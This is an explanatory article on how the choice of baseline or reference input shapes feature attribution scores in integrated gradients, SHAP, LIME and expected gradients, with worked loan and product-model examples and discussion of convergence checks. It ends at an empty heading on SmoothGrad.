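# Baseline choice and uncertainty in feature attribution

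## What feature attribution is and why it needs a reference input

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes in a list of values called features (an applicant's income and savings, the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review) and returns a number, such as a credit rating or the probability that the photograph shows a wolf. An attribution method gives each feature a score, which is positive if the feature raised the output, negative if the feature lowered it, and near zero if the feature made little difference.

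People want such scores because they cannot tell how much each feature matters by inspecting a complex model. A linear model has one coefficient per feature, which largely describes that feature's effect. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees perform too many operations to be understood this way, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

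Feature attribution is often used to find faults in models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 people its predictions, first alone and then with attributions. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, noticed that a chemistry network gave several atoms in one molecule identical scores although the atoms had different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw in the network's architecture. They also applied attribution to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, where a specialist can check whether the high-scoring pixels fall on lesions.

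A US creditor that turns down a credit application must disclose the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) derives such reasons from feature attribution scores.

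All these scores describe the model. A high score for blood pressure in a model of mortality does not show that lowering a patient's blood pressure would save their life. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that attributions can be interpreted causally only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

### What "absent" means

The natural way to measure a feature's contribution is to compare the model's output with and without it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 explanation methods that work by simulating feature removal. But a credit model that takes income as an input needs a number for it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. Whoever wants the explanation therefore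 has to decide what the model should receive in place of the removed feature. Researchers call this the problem of missingness.

Much of the mathematics of feature attribution comes from game theory, where leaving out a participant is straightforward. If a company's profit depends on which employees come to work, the company still has a profit when one of them stays home. A model that takes blood sugar as an input, however, has no output for a patient without a blood sugar level. One common substitute is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses blood sugar to show what can go wrong with this choice. A level of zero would be fatal, so it is a poor stand-in for an unknown level.

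The usual solution is a reference input, a complete input whose values stand in for the absent features. Most papers call it a baseline, a word that also means a rival method in a comparison. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices as a vector of zeros, the population average, inputs from the training data, and a choice suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. Many methods replace the single reference with a set of inputs called background data. They draw values for the absent features from this set and average over its inputs.

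One way to avoid substitution is to train a separate model for every subset of features, so that "without income" means a model trained without income data. The explanation then describes many other models, and Chen and colleagues find it unsatisfying to call it an explanation of the original one.

### A loan model with two explanations

An invented lender rates applicants by the formula

$$f = 2 \times \text{income} + 1 \times \text{savings},$$

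with both amounts in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 4 gets a rating of 14. In a linear model, feature $i$ with coefficient $w_i$ contributes $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x$ is the applicant and $x'$ is the reference input. Here are the scores against an applicant with nothing and against an average applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 1.

| Reference input | Rating at the reference | Score for income | Score for savings | Sum |
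|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 × (5 − 0) = 10 | 1 × (4 − 0) = 4 | 14 |
| (4, 1) | 9 | 2 × (5 − 4) = 2 | 1 × (4 − 1) = 3 | 5 |

Income ranks first in one row and savings in the other. The model is fully known, with two coefficients and no randomness, and the arithmetic is correct in both rows. The rankings differ because the rows explain different comparisons. The scores against (0, 0) explain why this applicant gets 14 when somebody with no money gets 0, and income accounts for most of that difference. The scores against (4, 1) explain why the applicant gets 5 more than the average person. The applicant's income is only a little above average, while their savings are four times the average, so savings account for more of the difference.

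It is easy to choose a reference input without noticing. Chen and colleagues point out that explaining a linear model by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value implicitly compares the input with zero. What zero means may depend on an arbitrary coding choice. In their example, a model uses height, weight and gender, and the reference is all zeros. A man's gender gets a score of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 under an equivalent model if the data code men as 1. Using the average as the reference removes this discrepancy, though the average gender value in that dataset is halfway between male and female.

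The same thing happens with methods that seem to have no reference. One such method multiplies each feature by the model's local slope. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that its implicit reference is the all-zero input. If somebody has standardised the data by subtracting the mean, the all-zero input is the average input. In the loan example, this routine preprocessing would move the explanation from the top row of the table to the bottom one.

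The same dependence appears in nonlinear models. Higgs and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard toy model of chaotic weather with three equations, whose states trace out two lobes. With the mean state as the reference, the attributions were roughly alike on both lobes. With an extreme state on the left lobe as the reference, importance was almost zero near that state and grew towards the right lobe. The network and the attribution method were the same in both cases, and Higgs and colleagues write that "neither picture is wrong".

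### Completeness

The last column of the loan table illustrates a property called completeness. The scores add up to the prediction minus the prediction at the reference:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. With background data, the average prediction over the set takes the place of $f(x')$. Completeness makes the scores easy to read as shares, but the reference fixes the amount to be shared: 14 in one row, 5 in the other.

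Completeness can hold for any reference, so it doesn't determine which one to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference at which the output is close to zero, because the scores then divide up the prediction itself. They add that the reference should also convey a complete absence of signal. The first condition alone is not enough, as the loan model shows. An applicant with an income of 2 and net debts of 4 has a rating of 2 × 2 − 4 = 0, the same as the applicant with nothing. Against that reference, income scores 6 and savings score 8. The total is still 14, but the ranking has reversed again.

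### Where the reference enters three common methods

The loan model's score is easy to divide among its features because an extra unit of income adds 2 points for every applicant. In most models, a feature's effect depends on its own value and on the values of the other features, and attribution methods differ in how they handle this.

**Integrated gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, works with the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one nudges each feature. The gradient at the input alone can mislead. Take the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, which would suggest that $x$ does not matter, although the output is 1 higher than at $x = 0$. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input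 and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is ½, and ½ × 2 gives the full difference of 1. The reference appears twice in the formula, as the start of the line and in the factor $x_i - x'_i$. Because of that factor, a feature that equals its reference value always scores zero, however much the model depends on it.

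**The Shapley value** comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a payoff among players. It needs a value function $v(S)$, a rule that gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Feature $i$ then gets its average effect over all the orders in which one could add the $d$ features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr].$$

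The reference is implicit in the value function $v$. The simplest value function runs the model with the applicant's values for the features in $S$ and the reference's values for the rest. With the average applicant as the reference, the loan model gives $v = 9$ when $S$ is empty, 11 with income alone, 12 with savings alone and 14 with both. Income adds 2 whether it comes first (9 to 11) or second (12 to 14), and savings add 3 either way.

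Lundberg and Lee built SHAP, a widely used family of methods, on this formula. They proved that, once the rule for absent features is fixed, only one set of additive scores has three properties they consider desirable. That rule is a premise of the theorem, so the theorem alone does not show that SHAP gives the right explanation, although people sometimes use it to argue this.

**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many perturbations of the input, each with some features switched off, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. A string $z'$ of ones and zeros records which features are on, and $z$ is the actual input that the string stands for. In the version with a constant term, LIME looks for the scores that minimise

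$$\sum_{z'} \pi_x(z) \bigl( f(z) - g(z') \bigr)^2, \qquad g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i ,$$

where the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for perturbations closer to the original input. LIME also limits how many features the explanation may use. The reference hides in the step from $z'$ to $z$, since somebody has to decide what a zero does. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues delete the word; for images, they paint the patch grey. In the loan model, with the average applicant's values for whatever is off, the four possible perturbations have ratings of 9, 11, 12 and 14. The line 9 + 2 × (income on) + 3 × (savings on) fits them perfectly, whatever the weights.

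KernelSHAP, one of the SHAP methods, solves the same kind of fitting problem as LIME, but with weights that produce Shapley values. LIME's weights do not guarantee Shapley values, and its scores may not satisfy completeness.

So on the loan model, all three methods agree when they share a reference, and all reverse the ranking when the reference changes. On other models, they can differ even with the same reference. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0). Integrated gradients attributes the whole difference in output, 1, to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the reference to the input. The Shapley value gives each number ½, because neither has any effect while the other is still 0. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat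 subjective".

They also hoped to show that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a certain list of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Such axioms govern how to divide the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ once someone has chosen $x'$.

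### Choosing the reference and estimating the scores

Chen and colleagues trace the large number of Shapley methods to two differences, in how the methods remove features and in how they keep the computation tractable. The same division applies to feature attribution more widely. Choosing a reference defines the quantity the scores are meant to represent, and estimation then computes that quantity, usually only approximately.

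Shapley values are hard to compute exactly because the formula needs the model's output for every subset of features, and thirty features have more than a billion subsets. Software therefore estimates the values by sampling, so the results can vary between runs. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) warns that repeated runs of methods such as LIME on the same input, with the same settings, may give vastly different explanations. Estimation is less of a problem for integrated gradients, which in practice replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise users to check that the scores add up as completeness requires and to take more steps if they do not.

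More computation generally reduces errors of this kind, but not the disagreement between the two rows of the loan table. A million more samples against (0, 0) would only confirm the 10 and the 4, and either row would pass the completeness check.

With background data, the problems of choice and estimation both arise in building the reference set. The analyst first chooses which people belong in it. Chen and colleagues mention comparing an older man's predicted risk of death with that of other older men, which is a different question from comparing it with everybody's. If the analyst then saves time by drawing a few hundred people at random from the chosen group, the result is an estimate of what the whole group would give.

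The choice of reference inputs remains even when there is almost no estimation error. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts an applicant's features into six blocks, so 64 model evaluations per reference give the blocks' Shapley values exactly. It compares each declined applicant with 50 applicants who narrowly passed (30 in one dataset), and it has two policies for picking them, neither of which follows from the Shapley formula. One draws on the near-passing group broadly, while the other takes the near-passing applicants whom the model's decision trees treat most like the declined one.

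## How one reference input shapes an integrated gradients explanation

Small cases worked by hand can show how the reference input affects integrated gradients. Take a model that multiplies its two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. At the input (2, 3), its output is 6. In the loan model, an extra unit of income added 2 for everybody. Here, an extra unit of $x_1$ adds 3 when $x_2$ is 3 and nothing when $x_2$ is 0, so the choice of reference input matters.

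### The computation step by step

Software replaces the integral in the formula with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\phi_i \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i} .$$

Integrated gradients first places $m$ evenly spaced points on the straight line from the reference to the input. If the input is a photograph and the reference is a black image, these points are copies of the photograph that brighten from nearly black to normal. The method computes the gradient of the model's output at each point, averages the gradients, and multiplies each feature's average by that feature's difference from the reference. The multiplication converts a rate (change in output per unit of the feature) into an amount of change in output.

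For the product model, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$. Here is the computation for the reference (0, 0) with four steps.

| Fraction of the way | Interpolated input | Gradient for $x_1$ | Gradient for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | (0.5, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| ½ | (1, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1 |
| ¾ | (1.5, 2.25) | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 1 | (2, 3) | 3 | 2 |
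| Average gradient | | 1.875 | 1.25 |
| Difference from the reference | | 2 | 3 |
| Score | | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The scores add up to 7.5, although the output rose by only 6. The formula takes each gradient at the far end of its step, where this function is steepest, so the sum overshoots. With $m$ steps the total is $6 + 6/m$, which gives 6.3 for 20 steps and 6.06 for 100. Both exact scores are 3.

### Saturation and the convergence check

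The earlier function that rises to 1 and then goes flat is an example of saturation, which is common in image classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots saturation in Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The output for the correct class rises early along the path from the reference to the photograph, then barely changes. Integrated gradients includes the early rise, which the gradient at the photograph itself would not reflect.

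Integrated gradients also includes gradients from the flat stretch of the path, where the output barely changes. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the path at the point where the output had made 90% of its rise. For the network Inception-v3, this point came 28% of the way along the path, averaged over 2,500 photographs. The scores from the rest of the path were about 2.5 times as large as those from the early part, but they contributed only a tenth of the total because large positive and negative scores cancelled. The full explanation also resembled the one from the flat stretch more closely than the one from the rise (cosine similarities of 0.88 and 0.63, where 1 means the same pattern). Integrated gradients therefore avoids the zero-gradient problem but doesn't guarantee that the scores come mainly from the part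 of the path where the output rose. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the output and the gradients along the path.

The usual way to check whether $m$ is large enough is to test completeness by comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$. How large a gap to accept is a matter of judgement. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest comparing the gap with the size of the output, and use 500 steps. The number of steps needed depends on the model. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies the method to a language model, used 512 steps for 123 of its references and 2,048 for the other five.

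Checking that the scores add up to the difference in output can miss errors, because errors in the scores can cancel. Take $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at the input (1, 1), with the reference (0, 0). The exact scores are 1 and −1, but a single step gives 2 and −2. Both pairs add up to 0, the true difference in output, so the check passes even though the single-step scores are twice the correct size.

A better test is to double the number of steps and see whether the scores change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining Earth-system models, reports this comparison alongside the completeness gap. The gap and the scores can settle at different speeds. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses the same kind of integral to score routes through a network, and its completeness error was below 1% of the output difference even at the smallest number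 of steps. The lists of top-ranked routes needed more steps to settle, and at 64 steps they overlapped by more than 90% with the 512-step lists on the vast majority of images.

### One total, several ways to divide it

Suppose the sum has converged. For the product model, the exact scores against a reference $(r_1, r_2)$ are

$$\phi_1 = (2 - r_1)\,\frac{r_2 + 3}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = (3 - r_2)\,\frac{r_1 + 2}{2},$$

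since the average of $x_2$ along a straight line is halfway between its two ends, and likewise for $x_1$.

| Reference input | Output at the reference | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Three of these references give an output of exactly 0, so they meet the recommendation that the output at the reference should be near zero, and each leaves 6 to explain. Yet $x_1$ gets half, none or all of that 6, depending on the reference. With (2, 0), $x_1$ already has its final value and only $x_2$ changes, so $x_2$ gets all 6. With (1, 1), both features are partly present from the start and the output is already 1, which leaves only 5 to explain, and $x_2$ gets more of it than $x_1$ because it changes more.

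### Blindness to the reference value

In the row for (2, 0), $x_1$ gets a score of 0, although changing $x_1$ to 0 would make the output 0. This is because each score has a factor of $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero for any feature that equals its reference value.

Sturmfels and colleagues show how the reference affects explanations of image classifications. Inception V4 correctly recognises a killer whale, but with a black reference the black parts of the animal receive no attribution. If the reader selects another reference colour in their interactive figure, pixels of that colour drop out of the explanation instead, even where they belong to the main object. In their blood sugar example, an all-zero reference would give blood sugar a score of 0 for a patient whose level was 0, even though that level is dangerous.

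A black reference biases the scores towards bright objects, and the bias grows with brightness. A dark grey pixel with a value of 0.1 is a tenth as far from black as a white pixel, so with equal gradients it gets a tenth of the score.

Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value. This is by design, since a missing feature should not get credit, but the reasoning holds only if the baseline value means "missing". In a photograph of a killer whale, black pixels carry information about the whale, yet a black baseline gives them no credit because it uses the same value for black and for missing.

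### Four other single images

If every plain colour has this flaw, a reference with varied pixels might do better. Sturmfels and colleagues try four.

The *maximum distance* reference is the valid image furthest from the photograph. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.3 becomes 1 and a pixel of 0.7 becomes 0. Every pixel therefore differs from its reference by at least half the range, and none can score zero merely because it matches. Using it assumes that a reference only needs to be different. But the result looks like a harsh negative of the photograph, with its outlines still visible. It contains so much information about the original that the scores no longer explain the prediction relative to a lack of information.

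A *blurred* copy of the photograph comes closer to what people mean by missing information, since they know what it is like not to see the details. Using it assumes that the information is in those details. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which hardly changes a pixel that already looks like its neighbours. Edges and textures therefore score high and smooth areas score low. The middle of the whale's large black flank stays black under the blur, so it gets little attribution, just as it does with a black baseline. The user also has to choose how strong to make the blur.

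*Uniform noise* gives each pixel a random value from the valid range. It favours no colour and retains nothing of the photograph. However, it assumes that pixels vary independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in real images tend to be alike. In any one draw, some random pixels will also be close to the real ones, giving those pixels near-zero scores. The affected pixels change from draw to draw, so the explanation contains specks that have nothing to do with the model.

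*Gaussian noise* is centred on the photograph, with a width that the user sets. It carries the same risk of accidental matches. If the noise is slight, the reference is almost the same picture, so the output hardly differs between the two and there is little to explain. If the noise is very strong, the reference approaches uniform noise, because the pixel values have to stay within the valid range. Averaging over many draws removes the specks from either kind of noise, but it requires choosing a distribution.

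### What happens when the data shift

The height, weight and gender example showed that the meaning of an all-zero reference depends on how somebody encoded the data. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this into a precise argument. They trained a network to read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and derived a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. The second network differs only in the constants of its first layer. If a unit computes $w^\top x + b$ and every input shifts by $m$, subtracting $w^\top m$ from the constant cancels the shift:

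$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b .$$

With a reference of zeros, integrated gradients gives different explanations for the two networks, even though they have the same output and the same gradient for every digit. Zero is black, the colour of the background, in the first encoding and white, the colour of the pen strokes, in the second. The explanations are identical when the reference is instead the lowest pixel value in the data, which is black in both encodings.

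Using the lowest pixel value as the reference does not always solve the problem. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every input, with the network again compensating, the checkerboard appeared in the explanations for both references. They then built a shift from a hand-drawn cat, and a cat appeared as the explanation for a digit. People would notice a cat, but a similar distortion could go unnoticed in audio or text, where nobody can check the result by eye. Normalising the data beforehand can undo a particular shift, but Kindermans and colleagues do not regard that as a systematic solution.

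If the reference shifts together with the data, from $x'$ to $x' + m$, the scores stay the same, because neither the difference $x - x'$ nor the gradients along the path change. The failures come from defining the reference by a rule, such as "all zeros" or "the lowest value", and applying the rule after the shift. Choosing a reference in the original units and preprocessing it like every other input avoids this problem, but doesn't settle the harder question of which reference to choose.

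### A reference that has to line up in time

In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) reject the zero reference for electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, because no state of the heart produces an all-zero signal. They use a recording made while sitting instead, since cardiologists compare a recording with one made at rest. If the two recordings start at different points in the heartbeat, a point-by-point difference would compare different phases of the beat. To prevent this, they slide the resting signal by up to one heartbeat and keep the position where its inner product with the target is largest in absolute value. This shift is in time, whereas the shift in the work of Kindermans and colleagues was a constant added to the values.

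The researchers tried this on 54 people doing seven activities, from sitting to running, with a network that recognised the activity with 98.5% accuracy. The highest scores fell around the P and T waves, the two small bumps in each heartbeat. The tall spike between them, the QRS complex, scored consistently low. They find this plausible because exercise changes the spike least.

The choice of reference is a reason to read the scores more cautiously. Aligning two heartbeats for the best match tends to line up their tall spikes, because the spikes dominate the inner product. The spike is then nearly the same in both signals, so $x_i - x'_i$ is small there and the score is low almost by construction, even if the network could not work without the spike. The cardiologist asks what has changed since rest, and the scores do show this, but they do not show which parts of the beat the network needs.

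### The case for a zero reference

Zero remains a common baseline, and there are arguments for it. Sundararajan and colleagues asked that a baseline produce a near-zero output and contain no signal at all. They added the second condition because an attacker can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. That picture would meet the first condition, but explanations made with it could contain traces of the tampering. A black image shows no objects, so whatever appears in the explanation comes from the input. They say noise would also qualify, but black may give cleaner edges. For text, they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents the word, with a vector of zeros. This vector is not a valid word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limiting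 case of an unimportant word.

Both conditions can be checked on a given model. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of networks that detect patterns in molecules, uses a baseline with all atom and bond features set to zero. All 14 of its networks predict that this baseline contains no pattern, which justifies the choice much better than convention does.

The choice of reference sometimes makes little difference. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, studied a network that detects depression from brain recordings of 140 people. The ranking of the 19 recording channels stayed fairly stable when they replaced a zero reference with a second one. They describe this second reference as random noise with the mean and variance of the training data in their methods section, but as specific to each subject in their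 results section. The ranking was probably stable partly because they had standardised each channel, which made zero the channel's average, and partly because they averaged the absolute scores over time and over people before ranking the channels. Such averaging can hide large differences between individual explanations.

Cui and Fan (2026) defend the black baseline in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. They compare an explanation without a stated reference to a car's speed without a statement of what it is relative to. They argue that people describe a picture against black by default, and that both people and models base their understanding on pixel values, which implicitly start at 0.

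Cui and Fan also make a good case against the near-zero rule, which requires the model's output at the reference to be close to zero. An object detector outputs class scores and the coordinates of a box around each object. The detector DETR still produces boxes and scores when given a black image. A coordinate of 0 is just the edge of the picture, so there is no reason to want it at the reference. The problem is harder to see in classifiers because their last operation, softmax, pushes the probabilities of unlikely classes towards zero. Cui and Fan therefore define the reference by the input alone and explain the difference from whatever output results. The product model illustrates why this works, since the explanation against (1, 1) is sound as long as one remembers that it divides up the difference of 5 and not the full output of 6.

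Their argument for the number 0 is weaker. It appeals to how people see, which supports a black image, but black is not always encoded as 0, as the digit networks showed. Miglani and colleagues use a zero reference in their experiments, but the example they illustrate starts from a grey image, presumably because preprocessing had centred the pixel values.

### Can attribution error pick the reference?

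Cui and Fan also propose judging explanations by attribution error, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output, instead of by removing features or comparing the scores with human expectations. On 1,194 photographs, they compared integrated gradients with ODAM, which multiplies features inside the detector by a single gradient. For class probabilities, ODAM's error was 0.98. Integrated gradients had an error of 0.27 when applied to features from an early part of DETR, and 0.03 with features from a later part.

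These numbers mostly reflect the number of steps. Cui and Fan describe ODAM as integrated gradients with one step, and they used 256 steps for their own method, or 2,000 where the error was still large. In the product model, with (0, 0) as the baseline, one step gives a total of 12 and 256 steps give 6.02, while the correct total is 6. The later features did better because there is less of the network, and so less nonlinearity, between them and the output. Cui and Fan concede that the comparison is not strictly appropriate, since ODAM has a different implicit reference.

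Attribution error is another name for the completeness gap. Completeness holds for every reference when the integral is exact, so the error cannot be used to choose between references. For the product model, the gradient at the midpoint of the path gives exact scores. With the reference (0, 0), the midpoint is (1, 1.5), the gradients are 1.5 and 1, and the scores are 3 and 3. The same method works for the other three references, so all four explanations have an attribution error of 0, including the two that contradict each other.

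Some larger networks share this property. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for graph data built only from polynomial operations. With $L$ polynomial blocks, gradients at $2^{L-1}$ suitably chosen points give the integral exactly, up to rounding error, so three blocks need four gradients. This holds for any reference, so the attribution error on such a network would be equally low whether the reference was all zeros, noise or an unrelated input.

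Completeness also cannot determine which path to use. If the path from (0, 0) to (2, 3) raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$, $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 6, and completeness still holds exactly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use a curved path that introduces the coarse structure of an image before the detail. Completeness holds for their path too, and they treat which path describes the model more faithfully as an experimental question.

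A large attribution error is a useful warning about the numerical approximation, but the size of the error also depends on the method. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports a median error about 20 times that of ordinary integrated gradients on a biological dataset with 6,941 features. It explains that the causal variant has to approximate an additional derivative, and in tests on synthetic data the error roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled. A small error is much weaker evidence, because a rule that ignored the model's workings and gave every pixel an equal share of $f(x) - f(x')$ would have no attribution error.

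## Averaged and purpose-built reference inputs

Averaging the scores over many random references removes the specks that a single noise image leaves in an explanation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* presents this as a different idea of missingness, in which the reference for an unknown pixel is a distribution of possible values rather than the single value 0.

### Expected gradients

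Done naively, the averaging is expensive. With 100 references and 200 steps for each, one explanation takes 20,000 gradients. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, found a cheaper way. The integral along the path is also an average, over positions between the reference and the input, so a single random draw can pick a reference and a position together. They call the result expected gradients:

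$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i} \right].$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of references and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way along the path, with every fraction equally likely. Software draws $k$ pairs of a reference and a position, computes the expression in brackets for each pair, and takes the mean:

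$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} (x_i - x'^{\,j}_i)\, \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'^{\,j} + \alpha^j (x - x'^{\,j})\bigr)}{\partial x_i} .$$

Completeness still holds, with the average output over $D$ in place of the output at one reference.

Drawing references at random slows convergence. Take the product model $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (2, 3), and let the references (2, 0) and (0, 3) be equally likely. A draw of (2, 0) gives the scores 0 and 6 at any point on the path, and a draw of (0, 3) gives 6 and 0, so the exact average is 3 for each feature. After $k$ draws, the score for $x_1$ is 6 times the share of draws that picked (0, 3), and its standard error is $3/\sqrt{k}$. That is 0.3 after 100 draws, and halving it takes four times as many draws. Integrated gradients with 100 steps and the reference (0, 0) missed each score by only 0.03.

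In this example, every draw adds up to exactly 6, so the completeness check passes after a single draw, even though the scores are then as wrong as they can be. In a real network the sum varies between draws, and Sturmfels and colleagues found that it converged more slowly than for integrated gradients with the same number of samples. They call it subjective whether this is acceptable in exchange for explanations that do not ignore a colour.

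Erion and colleagues wanted to train networks with a penalty on their explanations, for instance to make neighbouring pixels receive similar scores, and rough estimates are good enough for this. Integrated gradients would need dozens or hundreds of extra gradients at every training step. Expected gradients needed only one draw per example, because the errors average out over the course of training, and the other examples in the same batch can serve as the references. Explaining a single prediction takes more draws, because the errors can't average out over training. The published pictures use 100 draws (Erion and colleagues) or 500 (Sturmfels and colleagues).

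### What an average explains

In the product example, each of the two references credits a different feature with the whole 6. The averaged scores of 3 and 3 suggest that the features have equal weight, which is false for both comparisons.

The averaged attributions, 3 and 3, also differ from the attributions computed with the average reference. The mean of (2, 0) and (0, 3) is (1, 1.5), where the output is 1.5, and integrated gradients from there gives 2.25 and 2.25. The only reference that gives 3 and 3 is (0, 0), which was never drawn.

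The averaged scores explain the gap between this prediction and the mean prediction over the reference set. That gap is worth explaining when the set is a meaningful group, such as all the patients in a clinic. However, the averaged scores describe the group as a whole and may not match the scores computed against any one member. Anyone who computes the average already has those individual scores, and reporting that the 3 for $x_1$ is an average of zeros and sixes would give the reader much more information than the 3 alone.

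Erion and colleagues write that their method avoids an arbitrary choice of reference. Pascal Sturmfels, one of that work's three joint first authors, is more cautious in a later article with Lundberg and Lee. They point out that the user now has to choose a distribution, and ask, "Have we simply postponed the problem?"

### Which distribution?

The reference inputs to average over are usually drawn from the training data. Supervised learning already assumes that training examples and future inputs come from the same distribution, so Sturmfels and colleagues argue that this distribution can also represent the values one would expect of an unknown pixel. Unlike noise, training images also keep the correlation between neighbouring pixels.

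Erion and colleagues tested this choice on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of how well an attribution method finds the important features. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of them, but typically by only around 2% (3.73 against 3.67 on one measure). The reported p-value of 0.00007 overstates the evidence because it was calculated as if the 18 measures were independent trials, when they are variations on one test with the same kind of data.

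*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) reports that expected gradients, which uses training images as references, often gives too much importance to irrelevant background. One would expect this from the factor $x_i - x'_i$, because a photograph's background differs from that of nearly every other photograph in the collection.

Their remedy is to draw references only from the input's neighbourhood. They cluster the training images by the model's outputs, divide each cluster again, and use the images nearest the centres of these smaller clusters. They motivate this with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a zero reference, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 2.5 and 3.5 at the input (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). Yang and colleagues call this misleading,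 because the function is $3x_1 + x_2$ at both inputs, so $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$. A nearby reference gives scores in a ratio of 3 to 1 at both inputs.

The zero-reference scores are also valid, because two thirds of the path from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) lies where $x_2$ has the larger weight. Scores measure which features matter locally when the reference is nearby, and which features built up the output from nothing when it is distant. Restricting the references to a neighbourhood selects the local measure, but the analyst must still choose the number of clusters, which determines how near a reference has to be.

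### Gaussian noise and SmoothGrad

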